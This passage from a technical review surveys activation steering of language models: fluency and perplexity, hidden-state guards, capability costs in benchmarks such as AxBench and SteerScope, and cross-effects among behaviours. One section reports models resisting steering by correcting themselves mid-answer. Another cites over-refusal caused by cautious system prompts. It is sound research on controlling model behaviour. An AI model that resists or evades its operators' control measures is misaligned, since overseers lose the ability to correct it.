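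On base models, when steering succeeded in injecting the concept, the text became much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. The model often just repeated the concept word. For example, Linear AcT with the target "carrot" made SmolLM3 write "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. The theory would predict this when steering is stronger than the sweet spot, because a few tokens then take most of the probability, and repetition in the context makes more repetition likely. Of the three steering methods, contrastive activation addition best balanced injecting the concept with keeping the text fluent and relevant.

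Prompting and fine-tuning did better on both counts. When asked for a myth, the fine-tuned version of the smallest Qwen3 model began a literary tale about a lone carrot thriving on a dark night.

The ranking reversed when the task was to remove toxicity. Macocco and colleagues used prompts designed to draw out toxic language and had the judge rate how harmless the continuations were. All three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did, often by a wide margin. This may be because removing a concept doesn't require making any particular words more likely. If a vector lowers the scores of toxic tokens and shifts the others about equally, the other tokens keep their relative probabilities and the model isn't pushed to repeat any one word. But toxicity was the only removal task, and the instructions used for prompting were fairly simple, so better ones might narrow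 the gap.

### Instruction-tuned models

Steering had little effect on the instruction-tuned versions. They mentioned the concept only slightly more often than unsteered models did, and most of their answers were indistinguishable from unsteered ones, though toxicity still fell somewhat. This weak effect matters in practice because chatbots are instruction-tuned. The steered models stayed fluent and kept following the prompt, but this is not evidence that steering preserves fluency, since it hardly changed their answers.

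It is unclear how far the result generalises. Contrastive activation addition worked on the instruction-tuned Llama 2 model it was developed on, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw their curves in both base and instruction-tuned models when they varied α over a wide range. The steering in Macocco and colleagues' experiments may have been too weak for the tuned models. If so, stronger steering would have affected them, with the usual loss of fluency. Macocco and colleagues recommend searching for the best settings for each model and goal.

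Among the Qwen3 models, prompting became more effective with size and steering became less effective. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports a similar case, using a vector built to stop models from abandoning a right answer when a user objects. On Qwen3-4B the vector reduced this behaviour from 6.1% of cases to zero, but it also nearly eliminated the model's corrections of wrong answers. On Qwen3-8B the best result was a fall from 4.8% to 3.2%, and on OLMo-2 7B the vector did no better than a random one. Models of about the same size can therefore differ in their response to steering as much as models of different sizes do.

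### Why perplexity is a poor measure of fluency

Many steering studies check fluency by computing the perplexity of the generated text under a separate language model. Macocco and colleagues compared this measure with the judge's fluency ratings across 48 combinations of model and method. The rank correlation was 0. Some of their examples show why:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.3 |
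| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.2 |
| A sentence about London's finance and population | 14.4 |
| A literary sentence about a dreaming rabbit | 17.5 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 |

Repetitive text and plain, well-written prose both get low perplexity because they are easy to predict. Unusual wording raises perplexity even when it is fluent, especially in short texts, which provide little context.

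A much simpler measure, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. Two copies of the carrot sentence contain 20 words but only 6 distinct ones, a ratio of 0.3, and with ten copies the ratio falls to 0.06. The ratio works here because the main fault of these steered texts was repetition. It would give a high score to a random list of words. It also falls as texts get longer, so it suits comparisons between texts of similar length. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect the subtler damage that better methods might cause.

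The finding weakens any fluency claim based only on the perplexity of generated text, including some claims for DExperts and FUDGE. It doesn't affect the cross-entropy tests by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, because they measure how well the steered model predicts a fixed set of human texts, so repetitive output can't improve the score.

### Guards on the hidden state

If strong steering harms text by pushing hidden states outside their usual range, pulling them partly back should help. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) combines two such corrections with a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

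Norm restoration rescales the steered state h′ to the length of the original state h:

h′ → h′ × ‖h‖ / ‖h′‖

Projection clamping measures the state's component along the steering direction and, if it is outside a set range, moves it back into that range. Suppose the original state is (3, 4), with length 5, and steering adds 5 to the first coordinate to give (8, 4). Norm restoration scales this back to length 5, giving about (4.5, 2.2), which shrinks the second coordinate by almost half even though that coordinate has nothing to do with the concept. Clamping the first coordinate to a maximum of 6 instead gives (6, 4), with the second coordinate unchanged.

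When Gemma-2 2B was steered away from toxicity, the three guards together cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. Because repetition also fell, the lower perplexity probably reflects better text. Eshraghi and colleagues did not test the guards separately, so the repetition penalty could account for much of the gain. They also compared only fluency, not toxicity, with and without the guards, and clamping can improve fluency simply by weakening the steering.

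### When preserving the norm does harm

The argument for restoring the norm assumes that concepts lie in a hidden state's direction, not its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity were almost as accurate after every state was scaled to length 1. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, accuracy for truthfulness fell from 81.6% to 81.1%. Probes given only the length scored near chance, with 53.8% on the same task.

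They then separated the two effects of steering. Let s be the steering direction with length 1, r the length of the hidden state, and u the direction of the part of the state perpendicular to s. The steered state is

βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) u)

Here γ is the cosine similarity between the steered state and the concept direction, and is unrelated to the γ of classifier-free guidance. The factor β scales the length, and β = 1 preserves it.

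A state of length 10 that starts perpendicular to the concept can be written as (0, 10). With γ = 0.7, preserving the length gives (7, 7.1), so the part unrelated to the concept shrinks by 29%. With β = 1.2 as well, the result is (8.4, 8.6). Plain addition reaches the same angle by adding 9.8 along the concept, which gives (9.8, 10). It leaves the unrelated part intact but makes the state 40% longer.

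At this strong setting, raising β from 1 to 1.2 reduced the perplexity penalty by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steering tasks stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. Plain addition with its strength adjusted for each token also had much lower perplexity than the version that strictly preserved length, though the two were close at weak settings. Perplexity was again measured on fixed Wikipedia text, so repetitive output can't lower it.

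Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that when the concept takes up a large share of a state with fixed length, too little room is left for other information. Another possible explanation is that the extra length weakens the later layers' reaction to the push. In Llama-style models, each block normalises the state before using it, so (7, 7.1) and (8.4, 8.6) give the next block the same input. But the later blocks' additions do not grow with the state, so they change a longer state proportionally less.

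Restoring the length after ordinary addition with a fixed α made little difference. This may be because a fixed push hardly turns the longest states, whereas methods with a target angle turn every state equally far. *Selective Steering* (2026), however, reports that preserving the norm is essential when rotating hidden states to change refusals, and that a rotation which altered the length nearly failed on two small models. That rotation changed the length as a by-product of its formula, and the comparison did not test a deliberate increase of 20%.

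These results suggest that uncontrolled changes in length can ruin steering, but the original length is not always best. Aparin and Gaintseva offer no rule for choosing the length. They steered at only one depth, with one type of vector. The largest factor they tried was 1.2, so the best value could be higher still.

### Steering a random subset of tokens

Eshraghi and colleagues also reduce the amount of steering, by adding the vector to each token's hidden state with probability p. At p = 0.5, the method steers about half of the tokens. Unlike Hu and colleagues' selection by entropy, it doesn't require deciding which tokens matter.

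On LLaMA-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. Making the model express fear or sadness took more, with 70% of tokens needed to keep over 75% of the effect. Gemma-2 2B showed the same difference between tasks:

| p | Reduction in toxicity score | Rise in fear probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
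| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

For toxicity, steering a few tokens in every ten gives most of the benefit. For fear, the effect grows roughly in proportion to the share of tokens steered, so skipping tokens weakens it. In the toxicity tests on Gemma, perplexity and repetition both rose steadily with p, so steering fewer tokens helps fluency, though it doesn't reduce computation.

A simpler way to reduce the damage is to lower α at every token, which may be more efficient under the α² law. For small pushes, the effect on the concept is roughly proportional to α. Halving α at every token therefore has about the same average effect as steering half the tokens at full strength, but under the law it cuts the increase in cross-entropy to a quarter rather than a half. The law doesn't account for how tokens influence each other and breaks down at high strength, so random steering could still work better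 in practice. Eshraghi and colleagues held α fixed in their main comparison and did not test this alternative. They did find that the best α rises as p falls, so the stronger push at each steered token offsets some of the benefit of skipping the others.

### Models that correct themselves under steering

Besides the loss of fluency, steering can also be limited by the model's recovery from it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that a steered model sometimes stops in the middle of an off-topic answer, writes that it has made a mistake and returns to the question, although the vector is still active. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while being steered toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a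 mostly sound explanation with a stray reference to optics.

The experiment used 38 everyday questions, such as how to add fractions or fold a fitted sheet, and sparse autoencoder features unrelated to them. For each feature, the researchers set the steering strength so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts wherever the text explicitly started over, and scored each one.

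Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in about half of these the last attempt was better than the first. That gives an explicit recovery rate of 3.8%. The rate was below 1% for Llama-3.1-8B and for three Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive for a correction to succeed. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track when it noticed a drift raised the recovery rate to 14.8%. The instruction made the model start over more often, in 31.7% of answers, but didn't make its corrections more successful. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction had the same pattern of effects.

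### What the controls establish

Without steering, the models never started over in 7,892 answers, so the behaviour comes from steering. Vectors built from random Wikipedia articles gave a restart rate of 3.6%, so the behaviour is not specific to autoencoder features. Four other judge models also ranked Llama-3.3-70B first.

McKenzie and colleagues then tested whether the model must detect the steering vector to correct itself. They gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It started over in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. On the same questions, the steered model started over in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a correction, and steering makes corrections less frequent and less likely to succeed.

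It is harder to explain why the text stays on topic after a correction. For 447 recoveries, the researchers compared the text after the correction with two other steered continuations. Text with no on-topic beginning scored 8.7 for relevance, text that followed an unsteered on-topic passage of the same length scored 30.4, and the real corrected text scored 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic words explain about half of the improvement and that something else must explain the rest. However, a case counted as a recovery only if the later attempt had improved, so the real corrections were selected partly for their success, while the other continuations were not. This selection may explain some of the remaining gap.

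There is some evidence that internal features contribute to recovery. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas switching off random features of similar activity did not lower it. But about half of the 26 were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, so the set is not a clear detector of drift.

The 3.8% counts only recoveries that the model put into words, so the true rate could be higher. A broader judge that also looked for silent recoveries proved unreliable. A human rater gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to answers that the judge had scored 8 or higher. The comparison between models is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose the layer for the 70-billion-parameter model after seeing that this layer produced more interpretable recoveries. And with only one model of that size, they can't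 separate the effect of size from that of architecture or training.

### Will steering fail on stronger models?

An undated online essay, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, predicts that steering will stop working, at least for methods that add a single vector. The model recovers from a push that is too weak and becomes incoherent under one that is too strong. If better models recover from stronger pushes, the range of usable strengths shrinks and may eventually vanish.

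The essay reports a small test on Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The test used a vector built from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" to try to make the models call the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. Five simple programming questions tested for side effects. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still program, but the largest became incoherent before it gave the wrong answer, so no steering strength worked. Two more questions, on three smaller models, also showed the range of working strengths narrowing as models got larger.

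Macocco and colleagues also found that steering became less effective as the Qwen3 models grew, and McKenzie and colleagues saw recovery most often in the largest model they tested. The upper end of the range may also be lower in larger models, since Aparin and Gaintseva found that strong steering raised perplexity more in their 70-billion-parameter model than in the smaller ones.

None of this shows that the range closes altogether. McKenzie and colleagues' steered Llama-3.3-70B scored 26 out of 100 on its first attempts and explicitly recovered in fewer than 4% of its answers. The caracara test used one basic vector and asked for a specific falsehood, which its author concedes may be unusually hard. Larger models may store such facts too redundantly for a single vector to override, yet be no harder to steer toward a tone or a topic. One commenter, using a method that works through the model's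 weights, reported no clear barrier up to Gemma 3 12B.

The commenters' main objection is that steering methods can improve along with models, for example by using better vectors or steering at several layers. The essay's author accepts this but replies that safety plans that depend on steering would then require someone to find a better method each time the old one fails.

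## What steering costs in knowledge, reasoning and instruction following

A steered model can write fluently and still get more answers wrong than the unsteered model. The capability drop from steering is the unsteered model's score minus the steered model's score on the same prompts. If a model answers 64% of exam questions correctly without steering and 46% with it, the drop is 18 percentage points. A negative drop means steering improved the score.

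### Comparing methods at equal effect

A loss of capability is hard to judge without knowing how strong the steering effect was. Suppose one method raises a concept score by 0.3 and lowers a capability score by 2 points, while another raises the concept score by 1.2 and lowers the capability score by 12 points. At a strength high enough to raise the concept score by 1.2, the first method might lower the capability score by 20 points. Researchers therefore run each method at many strengths and plot capability loss against steering effect. One method is clearly better only if it loses less capability at every level of effect that both can reach.

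Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, compare single points instead, but choose them to match. They find the strength α* at which the behaviour has moved a set fraction of the way to its strongest value, and compute

cost = accuracy(0) − accuracy(α*)

The unsteered baseline has to be the same version of the model that is steered. Storing Mistral-7B's weights in 4 bits lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering. If the steered 4-bit model had been compared with the uncompressed model, that loss would have looked like an effect of steering.

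The measured side effects also depend on the test. MMLU, the most common test of knowledge, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A model can answer each with one letter, so a method that steers only the last token position intervenes once per question. When Bhandari and Wade steered this way, MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength, but it fell from 80% to 36% when they steered all positions. They switched to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, because the model writes out its working and steering therefore acts at every step. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), steering all tokens with the best settings of earlier methods made models answer MMLU questions with fragments of web addresses.

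### AxBench and the lead of prompting

The benchmark that first put prompting ahead of steering dates from January 2025. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts from lists of sparse autoencoder features and added each concept to Gemma-2-2B's and Gemma-2-9B's answers to everyday instructions. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

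score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The harmonic mean is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. An answer rated 2 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, slightly below the ordinary mean of 1.67. If the answer ignored the instruction and its relevance rating fell to 0, the ordinary mean would still be 1.33, but the harmonic mean would be 0, so an answer that only repeats the concept word scores 0.

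Under this formula, a method can also raise its score while making the model worse at following instructions. A good answer without the concept is rated 0, 2 and 2, and scores 0. An answer that hints at the concept but loses half its relevance is rated 1, 1 and 2, and scores 1.2.

Prompts written by a language model for each concept averaged 0.89, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, averaged 0.62. The difference of means averaged 0.24 and sparse autoencoder features 0.17. Relevance fell steadily as steering strength rose for every steering method.

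Later work narrowed the gap, mostly by training the intervention on its effects. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors to make answers with the concept more likely than answers without it. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, such a vector scored 0.89, against 0.32 for the difference of means and 1.08 for prompting. On the newer Gemma-3-27B, prompting still scored higher, at 1.55 against 1.27. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute part of the autoencoders' poor results to badly chosen features. When they selected and labelled features with supervised data, the results came close to LoRA's.

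The method that overtook prompting imitates it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a written prompt changes a model's hidden states, and found that it moves the states of some tokens a long way and barely touches others. Adding one fixed vector everywhere does nothing of the kind. Their method, A-PSR, makes the following change at every layer:

h → h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × z

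The vector z gives the direction, and the middle term sets a separate strength for each token. Training adjusts w, b and z until the hidden states resemble those produced by a prompt. A-PSR scored 0.87 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.12 on the 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.73 and 1.08 for prompting. On the smaller model, A-PSR's answers were noticeably less relevant to the question.

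### SteerScope's broader test

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether such leads hold when more kinds of damage are counted. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models. It uses 500 concepts, or 50 for the most resource-intensive tests. Nineteen of the methods change hidden states, and the other four are two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning.

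SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures how strongly the concept appears in the answers. Three measure how well a method works in other languages, with less training data and with different training examples. The remaining eleven measure side effects:

- relevance to the instruction, and accuracy on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check
- fluency
- knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE) and mathematics (MATH)
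- truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, attack success rate and overrefusal

For each side effect, Yang and colleagues subtract the steered score from the unsteered one, reversing the sign where lower is better, and divide by the metric's range. The average of the eleven results is the composite side effect. A value of 0.10 means the metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their ranges. The composite can hide a large loss on one metric, since a 55-point drop in mathematics with no other change would give a composite of only 0.05.

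On both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt also had a larger composite side effect. At the strength with the best harmonic-mean score, A-PSR raised concept expression, scored from 0 to 2, by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one. Its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, respectively.

A separate comparison on 50 text concepts shows how this affects the answers. All figures are changes from the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2, for requests in English.

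| Model | Method | Concept gain | Instruction loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Written prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
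| Gemma-2-9B | A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

On the larger model, the written prompt beat both LoRA and the difference of means in every column. The difference of means reduced relevance ten times as much as the prompt did, with less than half the effect. On the smaller model, A-PSR reduced relevance more than four times as much as the prompt did. Its harmonic-mean score still rose by 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the prompt, because its stronger concept raised the score more than its weaker relevance lowered it.

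In SteerScope, A-PSR had two advantages over the written prompt. It reached higher levels of concept expression, and an operator can adjust its strength continuously, whereas a given prompt has one fixed strength. But changing the prompt's wording also gives some control over strength. On the larger model, a blunt fixed instruction to include the concept even where it made no sense produced a gain of 1.45, above A-PSR's 1.41, with an instruction loss of 0.51.

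A-PSR's advantage also depends on the amount of labelled data. The main tests used 144 labelled examples per concept. With only 24, its harmonic-mean gain was lower than the written prompt's on both models (0.63 against 0.79 on one, and 0.91 against 1.06 on the other).

### Weak pushes, learned interventions and other languages

At low strengths, some steering methods slightly improved the smaller model's MMLU accuracy. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, the gains disappeared or turned into losses. A general benefit from small disturbances would have remained after the reversal, so the concept itself must have interacted with the questions. Training has already optimised cross-entropy on the training text, but not accuracy on a particular exam, so steering in one direction can raise that accuracy while steering in the opposite direction lowers it.

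Learned interventions generally had better trade-offs than directions computed from averages or taken from autoencoders, probably because training accounts for their effect on the output. But training doesn't guarantee a good trade-off. On the larger model, one vector trained directly on example answers raised concept expression by only 0.19 points and lowered relevance by 0.70 points.

Yang and colleagues then gave the models the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using interventions trained in English. The concept usually appeared about as strongly as in English, but the damage grew. On the smaller model, relevance losses were larger than in English for 11 of the 13 methods with a usable effect, and fluency losses were larger for 9. HyperSteer, which uses an auxiliary network to produce a vector for each request, kept its concept gain at 0.80, but its relevance loss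 rose from 0.34 to 0.72. These losses are measured against the unsteered model in the same language, so they are not explained by, for example, the model's weaker command of Korean. The written prompt kept its full harmonic-mean gain, although its relevance loss also rose, from 0.11 to 0.20. An operator who tests a vector only in English could therefore badly underestimate the damage it does in other languages.

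### How far SteerScope's result generalises

Weighting the eleven metrics equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When all weightings were equally likely, in more than 99.8% of draws on each model no other method beat the written prompt on both concept expression and side effects. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, the figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. The overall result is robust, but for someone who cares about a single ability, the metric for that ability is more useful than the average.

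The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a more serious weakness. It rated concept expression, relevance and fluency. In the AxBench study, its ratings correlated with those of five people (0.58) about as well as the five agreed with one another (0.57), but neither figure is high. Averaging thousands of ratings removes random errors but not a consistent bias, such as giving too much credit for a bare mention of the concept. Seven of the eleven side-effect metrics don't use the judge because they have fixed answers or automatic checks.

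Both models are also small and date from 2024, and the mathematics test used only the easiest level of problems. All the single-layer methods steered at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and probably later than ideal. In AxBench, difference of means scored 0.30 at layer 10 of that model and 0.18 at layer 20. Prompting scored 0.70, so choosing a better layer would narrow the gap but not close it.

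### Larger models and stronger settings

An earlier paper, *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024), estimated that strong steering could in some cases reduce performance about as much as halving the computation used for pretraining, which it equated with a loss of about one point on MT-Bench. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, on topics including role-play, mathematics and coding, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. The estimate is often quoted without its setting, which was Llama-2-7B-chat steered toward refusing harmful requests at every token and in 21 of its 32 layers. The model's score fell from 6.53 to 6.05 at a medium strength and to 4.67 at the strongest.

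Prompting lowered the score there at least as much as steering did. Two system prompts that urged caution reduced it to 3.54 and 4.44, because the model refused too many harmless requests. Prompting's advantage in SteerScope, where the aim was to mention a topic, may therefore not apply to safety behaviours.

Stickland and colleagues reduced the harm steering does to answer quality by first training the model to give nearly the same predictions on harmless requests with and without a steering vector. At medium strength, the trained model scored 6.43 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.05 for the original model. At the highest strength, steering still lowered the trained model's score by well over a point. They also tried steering only requests that a classifier had flagged as unsafe. One of their two classifiers flagged none of the MT-Bench questions, so steering could not affect those answers.

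Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found large losses in accuracy on bigger models. They used Auto Steer, a commercial tool that selects several sparse autoencoder features from a description such as "be funny". They tested 14 descriptions on 171 MMLU questions and had the models write out their reasoning. Steering lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 46.3% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 85.5% to 73.4% on a 70-billion-parameter one. Ordinary prompts, by contrast, raised it slightly, to 66.2% and 86.9%.

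The averages combine very different results. On the smaller model, steering toward a concise style left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering toward humour reduced it to 32.2%. Academic answers are already fairly concise, so steering toward concision requires little change. Some of the loss came from formatting errors, because Sprejer and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it lacked the required tag. They also tested the tool at only one setting, so weaker steering might have had a much better trade-off.

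Other studies report small losses. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA typically changed by less than 5%. Braun cites MMLU losses of a couple of points for contrastive activation addition at strengths of 1 and −1. Differences in strength and answer length could reconcile these results with the large losses, if both matter as much as they appear to. Steering can interfere at hundreds of tokens in a page of reasoning but at only a few in a short answer, and an early mistake can lead to errors in the reasoning that follows.

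Steering fewer tokens also helps on current larger models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts telling them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back toward honesty or compassion. One method added the same vector to every token. Another measured each token's position along the steering direction and reflected it across a threshold only if it was below that threshold. With a threshold of 2, a token at −1 moves to 5, a token at 1.9 moves to 2.1, and a token at 3 stays at 3.

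Both methods recovered much of the intended behaviour. The uniform push did the most damage to scores on MMLU, MT-Bench and a third test of general helpfulness, and it made the models repeat themselves in long conversations. Reflection did the least damage. This agrees with Heyman and Vandeputte's observation that prompts also concentrate their influence on certain tokens.

### Effects on reasoning

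Steering can raise a reasoning score when the model has an ability it isn't using. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length. When the prompt called for an immediate answer, the model solved 36.8% of GSM8K problems. Steering a feature that triggers step-by-step reasoning raised this to 74.8%, and the average answer grew from 66 tokens to 651. By the definition above, the capability cost was −38 points. The model scored 77.4% without steering when it was allowed to reason as usual, so steering triggered an existing ability but did not improve it.

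Attempts to strengthen reasoning that is already under way have gone worse. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small experiment that amplified three features of Gemma-3-12B linked to reasoning text. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 26.7% without amplification and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features respectively. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%.

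The length of the reasoning is also hard to control. Bhandari and Wade steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters toward longer or shorter reasoning. Steering lengthened the reasoning gradually until answers ran to the token limit and collapsed. It could shorten the reasoning by only 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the models abruptly began to produce empty answers.

The kind of information a steering vector removes can matter more than the steering strength. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering that suppresses information about meaning so that models judge an argument by its logical form, whether or not its conclusion is believable. As the strength rose, scores on factual subjects fell sharply while formal logic often held up better, a difference that an average over all subjects would have obscured.

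Steering can also improve instruction following when the instruction itself is the target. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of formatting rules when they were in the prompt, and at most 71.9% with A-PSR and no written rule. When Heyman and Vandeputte combined the prompt with a version of their method that acts at one layer, compliance rose to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. The benefit depends on the steering method, since Sprejer and colleagues found that prompting combined with Auto Steer was less accurate than prompting alone.

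### Classifier-guided and contrastive decoding

SteerScope's 23 methods include no form of classifier-guided or contrastive decoding, so its ranking does not cover them. Separate experiments on these methods gave mixed results. For example, contrastive decoding improved performance on school mathematics but worsened it on trivia. The experiments differed in their models, prompts and aims, so their results can't be compared directly with those for prompting or activation addition.

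MMLU would be a poor way to make that comparison. A formality classifier would probably score the letters A and B about equally, so even very strong guidance could leave multiple-choice accuracy almost unchanged while ruining a written explanation. Tests that require a full written solution, such as GSM8K, would be more informative.

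## Changes in behaviours that were not the target

A cross-effect is an unintended change in one behaviour caused by steering another. For instance, a vector for thoroughness might also make a model admit doubt more often. Cross-effects can occur even when the model stays fluent and keeps its exam scores. They can go in either direction, and some are welcome, whereas general degradation lowers most scores together, as when repetitive text fails on both relevance and mathematics.

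Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, treat the two problems as failures of different kinds of specificity. General specificity means preserving fluency and unrelated abilities, and control specificity means preserving properties related to the target. They make robustness a separate requirement because steering can make a model less safe under attack.

### Measuring 67 behaviours against one another

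Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured cross-effects among 67 behaviours, including empathy, initiative, explaining code clearly and refusing borderline requests. They used three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and followed the same procedure for each:

1. Build a mean-difference vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, to be added at one middle layer and at every token.
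2. Find the widest range of strengths at which the text stays sound. Steering could raise perplexity by at most 20%, and the text could not be too repetitive.
3. At five strengths across that range, generate four answers to each of 96 prompts. The prompts include ambiguous requests, coding problems, messages from upset users and borderline-harmful questions.
4. Have a judge model, Gemma-4-31B, score every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4.
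5. For each prompt and behaviour, fit a straight line to the scores as strength increases, then average the slopes over the prompts.

Steering 67 behaviours on 96 prompts with 20 answers each takes about 128,000 generations per model. The average slopes form the cross-effect matrix, where the entry in row i, column j is the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j. The second step keeps general degradation out of the matrix.

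Suppose an operator steers toward thoroughness at strengths of −0.04, −0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04, and the average scores for admitting uncertainty are 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. The fitted slope is 6.5 points per unit of strength. Usable ranges differ between vectors, so Ong and colleagues multiply each slope by the width of that vector's usable range. Here the width is 0.08, which gives a cross-effect of 0.52 points.

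Vectors counted as sources of cross-effects only if they reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, which left 52 on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen. For each source and each other behaviour, a t-test checked whether the average slope differed from zero. Each Gemma model required 3,432 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about 170 of them would appear significant by chance even if steering had no cross-effects. Ong and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results below 5%.

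After this correction, 33% of the tested pairs were significant on Gemma-3-4B, 49% on Gemma-3-12B and 50% on Qwen2.5-7B. The average vector changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its own. Most of these changes were modest. The median was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and only 7% to 23% exceeded half a point. The largest change on Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering toward clear explanations of policy made the model show more initiative.

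Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This control covered just six cases with one random seed, so it is less thorough than the rest of the experiment. But Ong and colleagues also rebuilt the matrix from separate halves of the prompts, and the two versions ranked the effects similarly, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

### One pattern behind many of the effects

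A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. It ranges from answers that offer unrequested suggestions, give examples and explain the background to answers that are short and punchy. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 points and the score for initiative by 0.90.

Part of this pattern could come from the judge, which might give long answers higher scores on many behaviours. However, differences in length explained at most 19% of the variance in the effects, and the pattern remained after Ong and colleagues corrected the scores for length. In unsteered text, the strongest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance in scores. Steering therefore seems to create most of the connection between these behaviours.

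Making a chatbot more concise will probably also make it show less initiative, but this pattern would not predict every side effect. It accounted for less than half of the effect in 43% to 50% of the significant pairs. In the Gemma models, the pattern explained little of the effects on safety behaviours. In Qwen, refusing borderline requests was strongly tied to the pattern, so the same change in style could affect safety differently in different models.

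### Why similar vectors need not have mutual effects

A common way to check for side effects is to compare steering vectors. If a new vector has a low cosine similarity to the refusal vector, the operator assumes it will leave refusals alone. Ong and colleagues argue that this check cannot work in general, because similarity is symmetric and cross-effects are not:

1. The cosine similarity of vectors A and B is the same as that of B and A.
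2. A prediction based only on that number must therefore be the same for the effect of A on B as for the effect of B on A.
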